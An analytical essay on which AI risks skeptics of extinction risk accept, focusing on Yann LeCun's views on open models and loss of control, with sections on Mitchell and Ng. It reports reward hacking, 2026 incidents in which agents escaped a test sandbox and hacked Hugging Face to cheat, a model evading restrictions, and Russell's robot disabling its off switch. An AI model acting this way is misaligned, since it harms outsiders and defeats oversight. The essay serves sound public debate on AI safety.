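# Which AI risks extinction skeptics accept, and why most stop short of loss of control

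## The risks in dispute and what counts as a concession

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether the technology could wipe out humanity. Some think future systems could escape human control and kill everyone. The chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, signed a public statement in 2023 acknowledging a "risk of extinction from AI", according to WGCU's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025). Other researchers, the extinction skeptics, consider the chance of extinction negligible or too speculative to guide policy.

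Few extinction skeptics think AI is harmless. They worry about fraud, propaganda, biased software, lost jobs or the power of a handful of companies, and some have spent years on these problems. A skeptic makes a partial concession by accepting a serious danger of this kind while still rejecting the idea that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity. The common ground this creates with people who fear extinction depends on what the skeptic has conceded.

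### Kinds of risk

Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with AI, as when a scammer clones a voice to frighten a parent into sending money. Arguments about misuse are often about marginal risk, the danger that a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. In an accident, nobody intends the harm and the system has no goal that conflicts with its makers' goals. The system fails, as when driving software does not detect a pedestrian.

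A misaligned system may work very well, but toward a goal its developers or users did not intend. One type of misalignment, according to Fortune (2026), is reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised an example from an OpenAI technical report. An agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) was meant to recreate a piece of software, but it copied the answer, and the training process rewarded it for succeeding.

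Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human direction, in anything from a contained incident to a permanent and global failure. In a contained incident that OpenAI disclosed in May 2026, an internal model got round its restrictions and posted test results to the code-sharing site GitHub rather than to a company chat channel, Fortune reported. Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. The most often disputed example is that rogue versions of a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people, destroy humanity. Anthropic researchers raised this example in September 2026, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Near-term harms are those that existing systems already cause or will probably cause soon, among them bias, disinformation, surveillance and job loss. One example is a hiring program that marks down applications from women.

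Misuse, accident and misalignment describe how a harm begins, extinction describes its size, and "near-term" describes when it happens. They can therefore combine in ways that people tend to blur in public argument. Someone might misuse AI to start a pandemic, which could threaten humanity without anyone losing control of an AI system. A misaligned system might cause only minor harm, such as by cheating on a test.

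*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio 2024) groups the risks under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired the 75 experts who contributed. They placed both bias and loss of control under malfunctions. A skeptic who accepts bias but rejects loss of control therefore agrees that AI systems do things nobody wanted, and disputes how far this can go. The experts attributed many of their disagreements about the larger dangers to different expectations about what society will do to limit them, how well those steps will work and how fast the technology will advance. Accepting that biased software exists does not commit a skeptic to any view on those three questions.

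People use "power concentration" for two different fears. The commercial fear is that a few firms will dominate the AI market, leaving everyone else dependent on their prices, rules and mistakes. Bengio's group had this in mind when it listed market concentration next to "single points of failure". People with this fear often favour open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. The political fear is that a group will use AI to seize power over a country. A president might, for instance, replace soldiers and officials who could refuse an unlawful order with AI systems that always comply.

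The commercial fear depends only on AI being useful and expensive to build, while the political one depends on AI being able to do much of the work of an army or a civil service. That is already a large claim about AI's future capabilities, so someone who holds the political fear is closer to accepting the argument for misalignment risk, although the AI systems in their scenario obey orders.

### The standard argument for misalignment risk

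The argument comes in many versions. Most of them contain the following six claims, each of which leans on those before it.

1. Capability: developers will build AI systems that outperform people at most of the work that gives people power over events, such as research, planning, persuasion and hacking.
2. Agency: many of these systems will pursue goals over long periods, with no person approving each step.
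3. Unintended goals: training rewards behaviour that looks right to the developers, so a system can learn a goal that fits the training and departs from what they wanted elsewhere.
4. Instrumental convergence: almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so agents with very different goals would tend to seek these same means.
5. Failed oversight: a system more capable than its overseers could conceal such behaviour, or resist correction, until correction no longer works.
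6. Catastrophe: people would then lose control for good, and might die out because the system's plans used up or destroyed what they need to live.

The argument for loss of control depends heavily on instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 name for the idea that badly aimed systems would tend to seek power whatever their goals. Without that tendency, these systems would be faulty products, each failing in its own way. The argument does not assume that the systems are malicious.

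Because the claims form a chain, modest doubts about each one compound. If someone gives each of the six claims a probability of 90 per cent, assuming the earlier ones are true, the conclusion has a probability of about 53 per cent (0.9 to the sixth power). At 80 per cent for each claim it falls to 26 per cent, and at 50 per cent to less than 2. Two people who both find every claim at least as likely as not can therefore differ more than thirtyfold in the probability they give the conclusion. A believer can object that this method produces too low a figure, because it treats the chain as the only route to disaster and because people asked to put a number on six separate claims may lower each one out of caution. Even so, separating the claims makes it easier to see which ones a skeptic rejects. A skeptic who thinks present methods will never produce very capable machines rejects the claim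 about capability. One who expects engineers to build adequate restraints rejects the claim about failed oversight, but may accept all the claims before it.

None of the six claims is about criminals, propagandists or monopolists, so a person can accept the most serious warnings about all three without taking a position on the argument.

### Four strengths of concession

Skeptics can accept a risk in four ways. They may call it real, rank it above extinction, support some measure against it, or apply the reasons for taking it seriously to what an AI system does on its own.

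Here is an invented statement, from an imaginary professor, that contains all four:

> AI-written propaganda is already corrupting elections. It worries me much more than extinction does. Companies should have to test their models for it before they release them. A model that learns to persuade people will learn to lie to them, even if nobody asks it to.

The professor uses the opening sentence only to say that a harm exists. That is a small concession, and almost everyone in the debate would make it about some harm.

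In the comparison that follows, "more than extinction" may mean that propaganda is more likely, that it is coming sooner, or that it deserves the attention extinction now gets. People who put the chance of extinction at several per cent could honestly say that propaganda is more likely, so only someone who adds that extinction is negligible has taken the skeptic's position. Ranking a risk above extinction shows that the speaker takes that risk more seriously, but it usually also means giving extinction a lower priority. A stronger concession about propaganda can therefore leave the speaker further from the people who fear misalignment.

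In the sentence about testing, the professor calls for a specific action, and companies would bear the cost. That gives the concession practical value even between people who disagree about the reason for it, since a duty to test models before release could also reveal behaviour that worries the other camp. But the same remedy only happens to address both concerns. If a cheaper remedy for propaganda appeared, such as a reliable label on machine-written text, the professor could drop the call for testing without contradiction.

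In the first three sentences people make the propaganda and AI is their tool, but in the last the model deceives "even if nobody asks it to". By saying this, the professor has accepted the claim about unintended goals. A reader can check for this by asking who does the harm and whether it would remain if every user were honest. In the first three sentences it would not, or at least the professor has not said that it would. The professor may still reject instrumental convergence or catastrophe, so this is some way short of believing in extinction, but the last sentence is the only one of the four that addresses the standard argument.

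The date of a statement matters as much as its strength. AI systems changed a great deal during 2025 and 2026, and some skeptics changed their views as this happened, so a statement from 2023 may no longer reflect what its author thinks.

### The people and their fields

The best-known skeptics come from several disciplines. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng are machine learning researchers. LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, and now runs a company in Paris. Ng co-founded Google's Brain research team and the education company Coursera. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, included here because of a dispute over a California bill, is known for her work in computer vision. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, studies abstraction and analogy in people and machines. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist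 known for work on bias in facial analysis, and Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who taught psychology at New York University.

Arvind Narayanan, who directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, debated the risk of extinction with the former OpenAI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024). He was also a senior adviser to Bengio's group, as were several people far more worried than he is. He usually writes on the subject with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor.

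Professional training plausibly affects which claim a person doubts first. A linguist is likely to ask whether a text generator understands anything, a cognitive scientist how its abilities compare with a mind's, and a computer security specialist whose lapse gave the system access. Training cannot be the whole explanation, because LeCun and Bengio won the same prize for closely related work and came to opposite conclusions.

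### The events of July and September 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, a group of its agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for information that would let them cheat on the test. They began to escape on 9 July and attacked on 11 July, according to a Reuters report quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that they were its own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and rebuilt the affected machines. In August, OpenAI gave a fuller account,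 reported by Axios, which said the intrusion had reached 41 production servers and four private code repositories. The agents had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems.

Experts immediately disagreed about what had happened. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that people had chosen to switch off safeguards and that the system had followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University called the attack almost entirely self-directed. Both descriptions can be true, because OpenAI had told the agents to use complex attack methods but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

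The episode gives the standard argument limited support. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its models had used a substantial amount of computing power to get internet access so they could solve the test problem. The models sought a resource as a means to an unrelated end, as instrumental convergence would lead one to expect. But they had been assigned to hack, so their conduct is weaker evidence of how a system asked to plan a holiday would behave. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for using methods the company did not intend, which is more direct evidence on unintended goals.

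The argument reached a much larger public on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced on the social platform X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him in public and put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. By 27 September the question had reached Sunday-morning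 television, in CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*

Fortune (2026) noted that skeptics suspect such warnings help AI companies make their products look all-powerful. Coxon denied that his was a marketing stunt. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he pointed out that he had left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested, though he still owned a stake in OpenAI. Forfeiting the shares is fair evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't show that his forecast is accurate. The warning, as MPR News quoted it, was mainly about capability, describing systems that could soon "hack anything" and acquire real power, so a skeptic who doubted only a later claim would find little in it to dispute.

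Specialists continued to disagree about the July incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that AI safety researchers largely saw a crisis of alignment, while security practitioners largely saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. They consider the incidents primarily a security problem, but they also call for urgent work on controlling agents. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents and blamed badly designed test environments (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*).

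## Yann LeCun and control of AI by a few companies

LeCun's calm about the July incidents is consistent with what he has said about extinction since at least 2019. But he does have one large fear about AI, that a few companies will control it. He voiced this fear in 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook. He has since left to found AMI Labs, which Constantin describes as building world models for industry. A world model predicts how its surroundings will change, which LeCun thinks today's AI does poorly.

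### What LeCun accepts

In a message posted on X in late October 2023 and reproduced in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", in which an industry's biggest firms get its rules written to suit themselves. He said that people who warned of doomsday, including Hinton and Bengio, were giving these executives ammunition for their lobbying. If the lobbying succeeded, he wrote, "a small number of companies will control AI", which he said both he and the person he was answering would consider a catastrophe. In another message from the same series, quoted by DailyAI, he predicted that these companies would come from the American West Coast and China and would control "people's entire digital diet".

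He had explained the fear to senators on 19 September, at a hearing that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published as *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what he wanted for open models, LeCun asked him to imagine a time, perhaps a decade or two away, when AI has reached human level and everyone has an assistant that may be smarter than they are. People would use it for all their dealings with the digital world, and it would hold the sum of human knowledge. "That cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous," he said. He thought no single company could teach such a system all the world's languages and cultures.

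LeCun's concern is a version of the commercial fear about power concentration, although the harm is more to what people know and believe than to what they pay. It also assumes very capable machines, so he accepts much of the standard argument's first claim, which is about capability. But he doubts that today's large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, will lead to such machines.

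LeCun accepts the risk of concentrated control more fully than any other AI risk. He calls it real, ranks it above extinction, and supports keeping open models legal as a remedy. But in this scenario companies do the harm, using AI. If many independent suppliers offered AI assistants, the danger he describes would go away, whatever goals the assistants had learned.

LeCun also accepts misuse as a risk, but with much less alarm. *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), his written statement to the committee, mentions phishing scams and misinformation as things bad actors will attempt, as they have with earlier technologies. In an interview with The Hub in June 2023, shortly before he took part in the Munk Debate on AI and extinction, he called misuse a "legitimate concern" but said it was as old as the first tool. He said that people have always found countermeasures, and that the good people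 will have the more powerful AI because they are more numerous and better funded.

Senator Ron Wyden asked LeCun whether Meta could support a bill requiring companies to test their AI for bias affecting, for example, housing and health care. LeCun said the bill's basic principles matched his own thinking, but he did not commit the company. He also told the committee that the main problem with misinformation is spreading it, not making it, and cited Narayanan's research. He thought an industry-wide watermark for AI-made images was feasible but saw no good equivalent for text.

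LeCun accepts few AI risks and has resisted attempts to add more. In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that open generative models had been around for several years without anyone using them on a large scale for disinformation, cyberattacks or the design of pathogens. He compared such scenarios to the plots of James Bond villains. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) attributes to him concerns about exploited workers and stolen data but does not quote him on either, so it is weak evidence that he has these concerns.

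LeCun is equally doubtful about mass unemployment, which many others who reject extinction risk put near the top of their worries. At the Senate hearing he said that nobody can know what the main jobs will be in twenty years, only that there will be new ones. In May 2026 he called executives' warnings of mass job loss "extremely destructive" (Angelo, 2026, *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*). He advised listening to economists instead, because chief executives have an interest in making their products seem powerful, and said that AI does not differ in kind from earlier technological revolutions.

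### From concentrated power to open models

LeCun's posts and testimony contain an argument with six premises:

1. AI assistants will come to mediate nearly everything people read, ask and learn.
2. Whoever controls an assistant can influence what its users believe, by deciding what its answers include and leave out.
3. Training the underlying models costs so much that only a few large companies can do it.
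4. If those companies keep the trained parameters (the "weights") secret, everyone else has to take the assistant as its owners made it.
5. If they publish the weights, other people can adapt the model to their own languages, cultures and opinions, and no company decides alone.
6. Strict safety rules would make publishing the weights illegal, or too risky for any company to attempt.

It follows that strict safety rules would give a few companies control over what people believe.

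According to the sixth premise, regulation meant to make AI safer can add to the danger. If a law held developers responsible for whatever users do with their models, a company that runs its model on its own servers could manage the risk by watching for abuse and closing accounts. A company that publishes weights could do neither, because the model would be on other people's machines. The law would therefore burden open models most, even without mentioning them. LeCun said in his posts that concentration would follow "inevitably" if regulation ended open AI. If he is right, people who call for restrictions to prevent an unlikely catastrophe are helping a few companies gain control of AI, which is a more likely one. His strongest concession therefore puts him in direct conflict with those who fear extinction, and he later opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models.

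*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the fast.ai website, makes the same argument. It warns that the owner of a secret model through which all information passes could shape beliefs and censor at will. It also predicts that proposals to license powerful AI would shut out everyone outside a handful of firms.

The third and fifth premises are in tension. If only large companies can train a leading model, people who adapt open models depend on one of those companies continuing to publish its models, and it could stop whenever publishing no longer suited its business. LeCun told the senators that many people would contribute to the common system, as volunteers do to Wikipedia. Volunteers could adapt a model or supply it with text, but it is harder to see how they would pay for the computing power to train the next one.

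The sixth premise is true of some rules but not others. In his Senate testimony, LeCun welcomed requirements for transparency and common standards for red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults before others do. He told Senator Ossoff that the law should not force anyone to publish a model, and he accepted in his written statement that some models should stay closed. He objects to rules that would end publication, but has little objection to duties that developers of both open and closed models can meet.

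Another witness, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, described a middle course called structured access, in which a company lets outside researchers study a model at several stages of its training without publishing it. This would provide much of the outside scrutiny that advocates of openness want, but it would not address LeCun's main fear, because the company would still own the assistant.

The evidence that the companies were seeking regulatory capture is mixed. Fortune (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told lawmakers that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, although they would still need to "comply with things". The article also quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that safety was not yet as important a reason for the company's secrecy as competition. Sutskever's statement supports LeCun's suspicion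 that a commercial interest lay behind some of the safety talk, but it is far from proof that the companies planned to write the rules.

LeCun had a commercial interest of his own while at Meta, which was giving away its Llama models and stood to gain if other firms built on them. He told TIME that working there coloured his opinion "to some extent". His views on extinction and restrictions did not soften after he left, which suggests that Meta's interests do not fully explain them. AMI Labs gives him a different interest, because it is developing an alternative to the language models that he considers a dead end. These interests are a reason to check the factual premises, such as the cost of training, against other people's evidence, though they do not make any of the six premises false.

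Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* made a milder form of the argument on 31 October 2023. LeCun, Ng and Narayanan signed it, along with more than 1,800 others. The others included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, none of whom worked for an AI company. The signatories acknowledged that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but argued that the same is true of closed models and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power.

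The statement does not mention extinction, and it says its signatories disagreed about how to manage and release open models. A signature therefore shows only that someone rejected tight proprietary control as the sole route to safety. A person could sign it and still think LeCun underrates misuse, or even loss of control.

LeCun was still attacking restrictions on AI in the summer of 2026. According to *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA* (Alcolea, 2026), he said that blocking an AI because you think it is dangerous belongs to medieval obscurantism. No 2026 statement has been found in which he repeats his warning about control of AI by a few companies, so that warning should be cited as a 2023 statement.

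### Published weights also reach malicious users

The obvious reply is that anyone can download a published model, including people its makers would have refused. A company that keeps a model's weights private can reject dangerous requests, ban the people who make them and fix weaknesses as they appear. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses requests.

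Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing, said that publishing weights helps foreign governments just as it helps start-ups and hobbyists. Ding agreed with LeCun that openness spreads useful technology, but was less convinced that it reduces harm from specific, powerful models. He pointed out that OpenAI could block developers in China from using ChatGPT because it provided access through its own servers. Sutskever, in remarks quoted by Fortune, expected that causing great harm with such models would at some point be "quite easy", and that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing them was foolish.

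The first of LeCun's two answers to the senators was that open language models had been available for three years and "the harm has not materialized so far". This argument about marginal risk was reasonable in 2023, but it depends on how capable the models were. Three years without harm from models that could barely plan are weak evidence about the safety of later models that can find and exploit software flaws.

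His second answer was that AI is a better tool for defenders than for attackers. As evidence, he told TIME that Facebook's systems had automatically caught about 25 per cent of hate speech five years earlier and 95 per cent in the previous year. (If the second figure is a share of the posts that Facebook took down, it leaves out those nobody noticed.) But Facebook owns the network where the attack happens and can delete a post in seconds. If someone used a model to help design a pathogen, defenders would need months to make a vaccine, and having more defenders would not remove the delay.

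He also described Meta's precautions. The company had let only approved researchers download the first Llama model. Before releasing the second, it had filtered toxic material from the training data, spent thousands of hours on red teaming and invited expert hackers to try to break the model. Such tests make a model safer for people who use it unmodified, but offer little protection against someone who alters it afterwards.

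These answers depend on how large LeCun judges the harms to be relative to the benefits. He told TIME that the printing press also helped people spread falsehoods, and that society may choose to accept some misuse in return for very large benefits. He added that for people who think the risk is existential "the trade-off is not a trade-off". His case for open models therefore depends on his having already rejected the risk of extinction. Someone who takes that risk seriously can fully share his fear of a few companies controlling AI and still think open models are reckless.

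### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun rejects loss of control partly because he thinks intelligence does not bring a desire for power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article (LeCun, 2019), he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that humans want to dominate because evolution built them that way, and that AI has no such history. LeCun likes to cite orangutans, which are intelligent but solitary and, he says, have no wish to rule anyone. He also told The Hub that the most intelligent humans are not usually the ones who want to be leaders.

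This argument is a good answer to films in which a machine becomes conscious and hates people, but it does not address instrumental convergence, which requires no hostility. The orangutan example does not help much, because an animal that feeds alone would gain little from ruling others, so its behaviour is not evidence of how an agent would act if power were useful to it.

LeCun's other reason is that engineers can build safe objectives into a machine. He compares this to making jet engines reliable, which took decades of careful work that outsiders could not have imagined beforehand. According to Futurism, he insisted in his October 2023 posts that AI is not "some natural phenomenon beyond our control". He told The Hub that people will build it step by step, starting with weak systems that they can switch off, inside a sandbox (a closed test environment). In his view, if people could not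 make it safe, they would not build it, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars.

TIME's editors added a note to the comparison, pointing out that the trial and error that made flying safe killed thousands of passengers. Engineers could learn from those crashes because almost everyone in the world survived each one. People who fear extinction don't expect almost everyone to survive a failure of a sufficiently powerful AI system. LeCun's position therefore depends on AI progressing gradually enough that early failures are small, and on companies stopping when they see one.

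LeCun proposes a design he calls objective-driven AI. An LLM produces one word after another, and training only makes a harmful answer less likely. LeCun's system would search for a plan that completes the task and satisfies every guardrail it has been given. He told TIME that this would make forbidden outputs impossible by construction. Someone would still have to write the guardrails, but he considers that problem manageable because it resembles making laws for people.

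At the Senate hearing, Ding gave an example that applies to this design. OpenAI had trained a program to race a boat, but the developers had specified the reward badly, and the program learned to score points by crashing. When Warner took up the example, LeCun answered that it would be a mistake to extrapolate from the limits of current language models. But the boat program failed because its objective was badly specified, and it was not a language model. A machine that follows its guardrails perfectly would still go wrong wherever they failed to describe what people want.

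When The Hub asked LeCun which of his opponents' arguments he found most credible, he conceded more about misalignment than he has in any of his remarks about companies. He called current LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" and agreed that scaling them up to human level would not make them safe. He does not expect this to happen, because he thinks they lack essential components, and he bet that better systems would replace them within five years, by the middle of 2028. He also admitted that nobody had built his alternative, so "we don't know if it works". His confidence depends partly on a forecast about which technology will win, so someone who shared his opinion of LLMs but expected them to keep improving would have reason to be frightened.

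### The 2019 exchange on instrumental convergence

LeCun shared the Scientific American article on Facebook, and a long argument followed in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument in full. One commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being turned off, because it could not make money afterwards.

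Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and author of a widely used AI textbook, then gave a minimal example in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A nearby human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best policy is to press the button. Russell formulated this as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states, chooses actions and collects rewards.

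Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and *p* is the chance that the human switches the robot off first. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a desire for power.

LeCun made five replies:

1. Once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no further reason to preserve itself, and its owner can turn it off.
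2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Only someone "rather incompetent" would leave out a way to add new safeguards later.
4. Any machine is physically vulnerable, as people are to a virus that has no intelligence at all.
5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

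His second reply changes the payoff for pressing the button. If the designers attach a penalty *c* to harming a human, pressing yields 1 − *c*, so the robot presses only if *p* is greater than *c*. Zador's objection, that killing people is risky because they retaliate, also amounts to a penalty for pressing. Both men were right that Russell's conclusion no longer holds if the penalty is large enough.

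But a penalty covers only what the designers thought of. Zador himself suggested that an omnipotent robot could put a forcefield around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that he was also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that there are too many such exceptions to write into an objective one by one, and that companies are under pressure to sell a system before they have finished. The first reply is also limited, because it works for a single cup of coffee but not for the stock-market task, which never ends.

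Russell called his point "a simple mathematical observation", which is true within his example, but it is much less clear how far the point extends to real machines. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad later examined more general attempts to prove that artificial agents would seek power, and argued that the leading theorems face five challenges.

LeCun and Russell then argued about Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought the story unremarkable because the company had corrected the bad side effects after they appeared. He said humanity has always corrected agents with the wrong objectives, using education for children and laws for adults, and even for corporations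 and governments, which he called super-intelligent. Laws sometimes fail to correct corporations and governments, and he described that failure as "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI".

Before 2023, when he expressed his fear that a few companies would control AI, LeCun had already accepted that a powerful corporation can pursue aims that harm everyone and that the law may fail to restrain it. But he rejected the argument that people would lose control of AI. He thought machines would be easier to govern than companies, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly. Russell later offered fossil-fuel companies as an example of the law failing to restrain corporations, since they had seen global warming coming for decades and outmanoeuvred the rest of the world.

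Near the end, LeCun listed what he thought they agreed on: nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, and people must correct them when bad effects appear. The remaining disagreement, he suggested, was over the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could modify. He had accepted a mild form of the standard argument's claim about unintended goals but was rejecting its claim about failed oversight. He also said that no AI system at that time was truly autonomous, and that until someone had a plausible design they were "arguing about the sex of angels". That was a fair point in 2019, but it no longer justifies putting the question off, because agents now carry out long tasks by themselves.

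Bengio tried to mediate between LeCun and Russell. He was unsure whether people could solve the problem of misaligned values, but thought it reasonable to hope so, and suggested that a 99.9 per cent chance of success might satisfy LeCun but not Russell. He also worried that someone greedy for power could release a dangerous AI even if safeguards existed. He argued that the more power any agent has, whether a person, a company or a machine, the more damage its misaligned interests do and the less time anyone has to react. Bengio shared LeCun's distrust of concentrated power, but applied it to AI systems as well as their owners. By November 2026 he was warning, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that society was not ready for what was coming.

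### October 2026: leaky sandboxes and science fiction

LeCun told Fortune's Emily Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the rogue-agent incidents, in an interview published on 1 October (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do", but that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI laboratories did not understand the basics of cybersecurity.

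LeCun's explanation of why executives issue warnings had also changed. In 2023 he had accused Amodei and Altman of using fear to capture the regulators. He now called Amodei "deluded" and described talk of extinction as the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Calling Amodei deluded implies that he believes his own warnings, which weakens the charge of cynicism, though sincere warnings could still produce rules that favour a few companies.

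Eleven days later, at an event in Seoul, he said that an AI takeover was science fiction and argued against slowing development. The Korean reporter 박 (2026) gives his reasons in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. LeCun said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software development, mostly reproduces what people already know. He also said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. He argued that no superhuman machine will suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually and in many separate fields, and that with proper standards, building AI is safer than building jets.

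The exception for mathematics and software is large, because breaking into computers is a software skill. The point about fine-tuning is also hard to reconcile with his support for open models, since anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the caution away. It also implies less danger than his 2023 description of LLMs as intrinsically unsafe. The two statements are compatible if he meant that fine-tuning is enough for today's models but would not be for much more capable ones.

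By blaming poor engineering, LeCun accepts that AI agents caused harm their developers did not want and failed to prevent. That is a contained loss of control, even if he would not call it that. His claim that the agents did as they were asked is harder to defend, since nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. The claim holds only if a request for a result includes permission to use any means of getting it, and Russell's coffee robot behaves as if it does.

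LeCun concedes more about the people in charge. In 2019 he argued that designers would never be stupid or incompetent enough to leave out safeguards, and in 2023 he relied on a sandbox, or isolated test environment, and an off switch. He now says that some of the leading laboratories have failed to make the sandbox secure. He can fairly answer that a leaky test environment is a much simpler fault than a bad objective, that the damage was limited, and that aircraft became safe through failures of this kind. That answer is reassuring only if the laboratories improve faster than their systems do. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher made the same complaint about cybersecurity that week, and named the problem as one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world".

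## Melanie Mitchell and Andrew Ng in the exchanges of June 2023

Melanie Mitchell argued alongside LeCun before a voting audience at the Munk Debate in June 2023, but they rejected the extinction risk for different reasons. LeCun expects AI to reach human level and trusts engineers to keep it obedient, while Mitchell expected no human-level AI in the foreseeable future. That same month, Andrew Ng could not see how AI might kill everyone and asked people he respected to explain it to him in friendly conversation.

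### The motion and the votes

The motion on 22 June was "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Bengio spoke for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had led a public call for a pause in AI development. Mitchell and LeCun spoke against it. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four beforehand for The Hub and explained that he had defined an existential threat as one that would end human civilisation or damage it so badly that it could never return to its earlier course.

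Before the speeches, 67 per cent of the audience agreed with the motion and 33 per cent disagreed, as von Wendt (2023) reported in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. When asked, 92 per cent said the debate might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. The recording shows 61 per cent in favour, but the organisers later published a final result of 64 per cent in favour and 36 per cent against. Mitchell and LeCun officially won by a swing of three percentage points, although nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them.

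Such a small swing is weak evidence that anyone won. The number of people who answered the email is unknown. Even if they were a random sample of the audience, it would take about 1,000 replies to distinguish a three-point change from chance, and people who vote by email after a debate probably aren't a random sample. The totals show only the net change, so they cannot support the announcement by Munk Debates (2023) that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions. The swing would have been the same if 10 per cent had moved from yes to no and 7 per cent from no to yes.

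The votes also do not show how many people feared misaligned AI, because the motion covered every way AI might end civilisation. One reader commenting on von Wendt's analysis answered the question with "Yes, but not via misalignment".

### What Mitchell accepted

In her interview with The Hub, Mitchell said AI could magnify disinformation in an already polarised society, magnify biases and perhaps disrupt economies. She did not think any of these harms would "rise to the level of existential". She was optimistic that governments would regulate AI successfully, though she noted that companies asking for regulation sometimes also lobby against it.

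Griffiths asked Mitchell which of her opponents' arguments she found most credible. She chose malicious use, which she called the only plausible scenario. But she doubted that AI would give such people "some new, incredibly powerful way to destroy humanity", and she thought an attacker would have to get through too many layers of a complex society. She repeated this argument about marginal risk on stage, adding that terrorists could attempt a devastating attack with or without AI, according to a machine-made summary of the recording, Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*.

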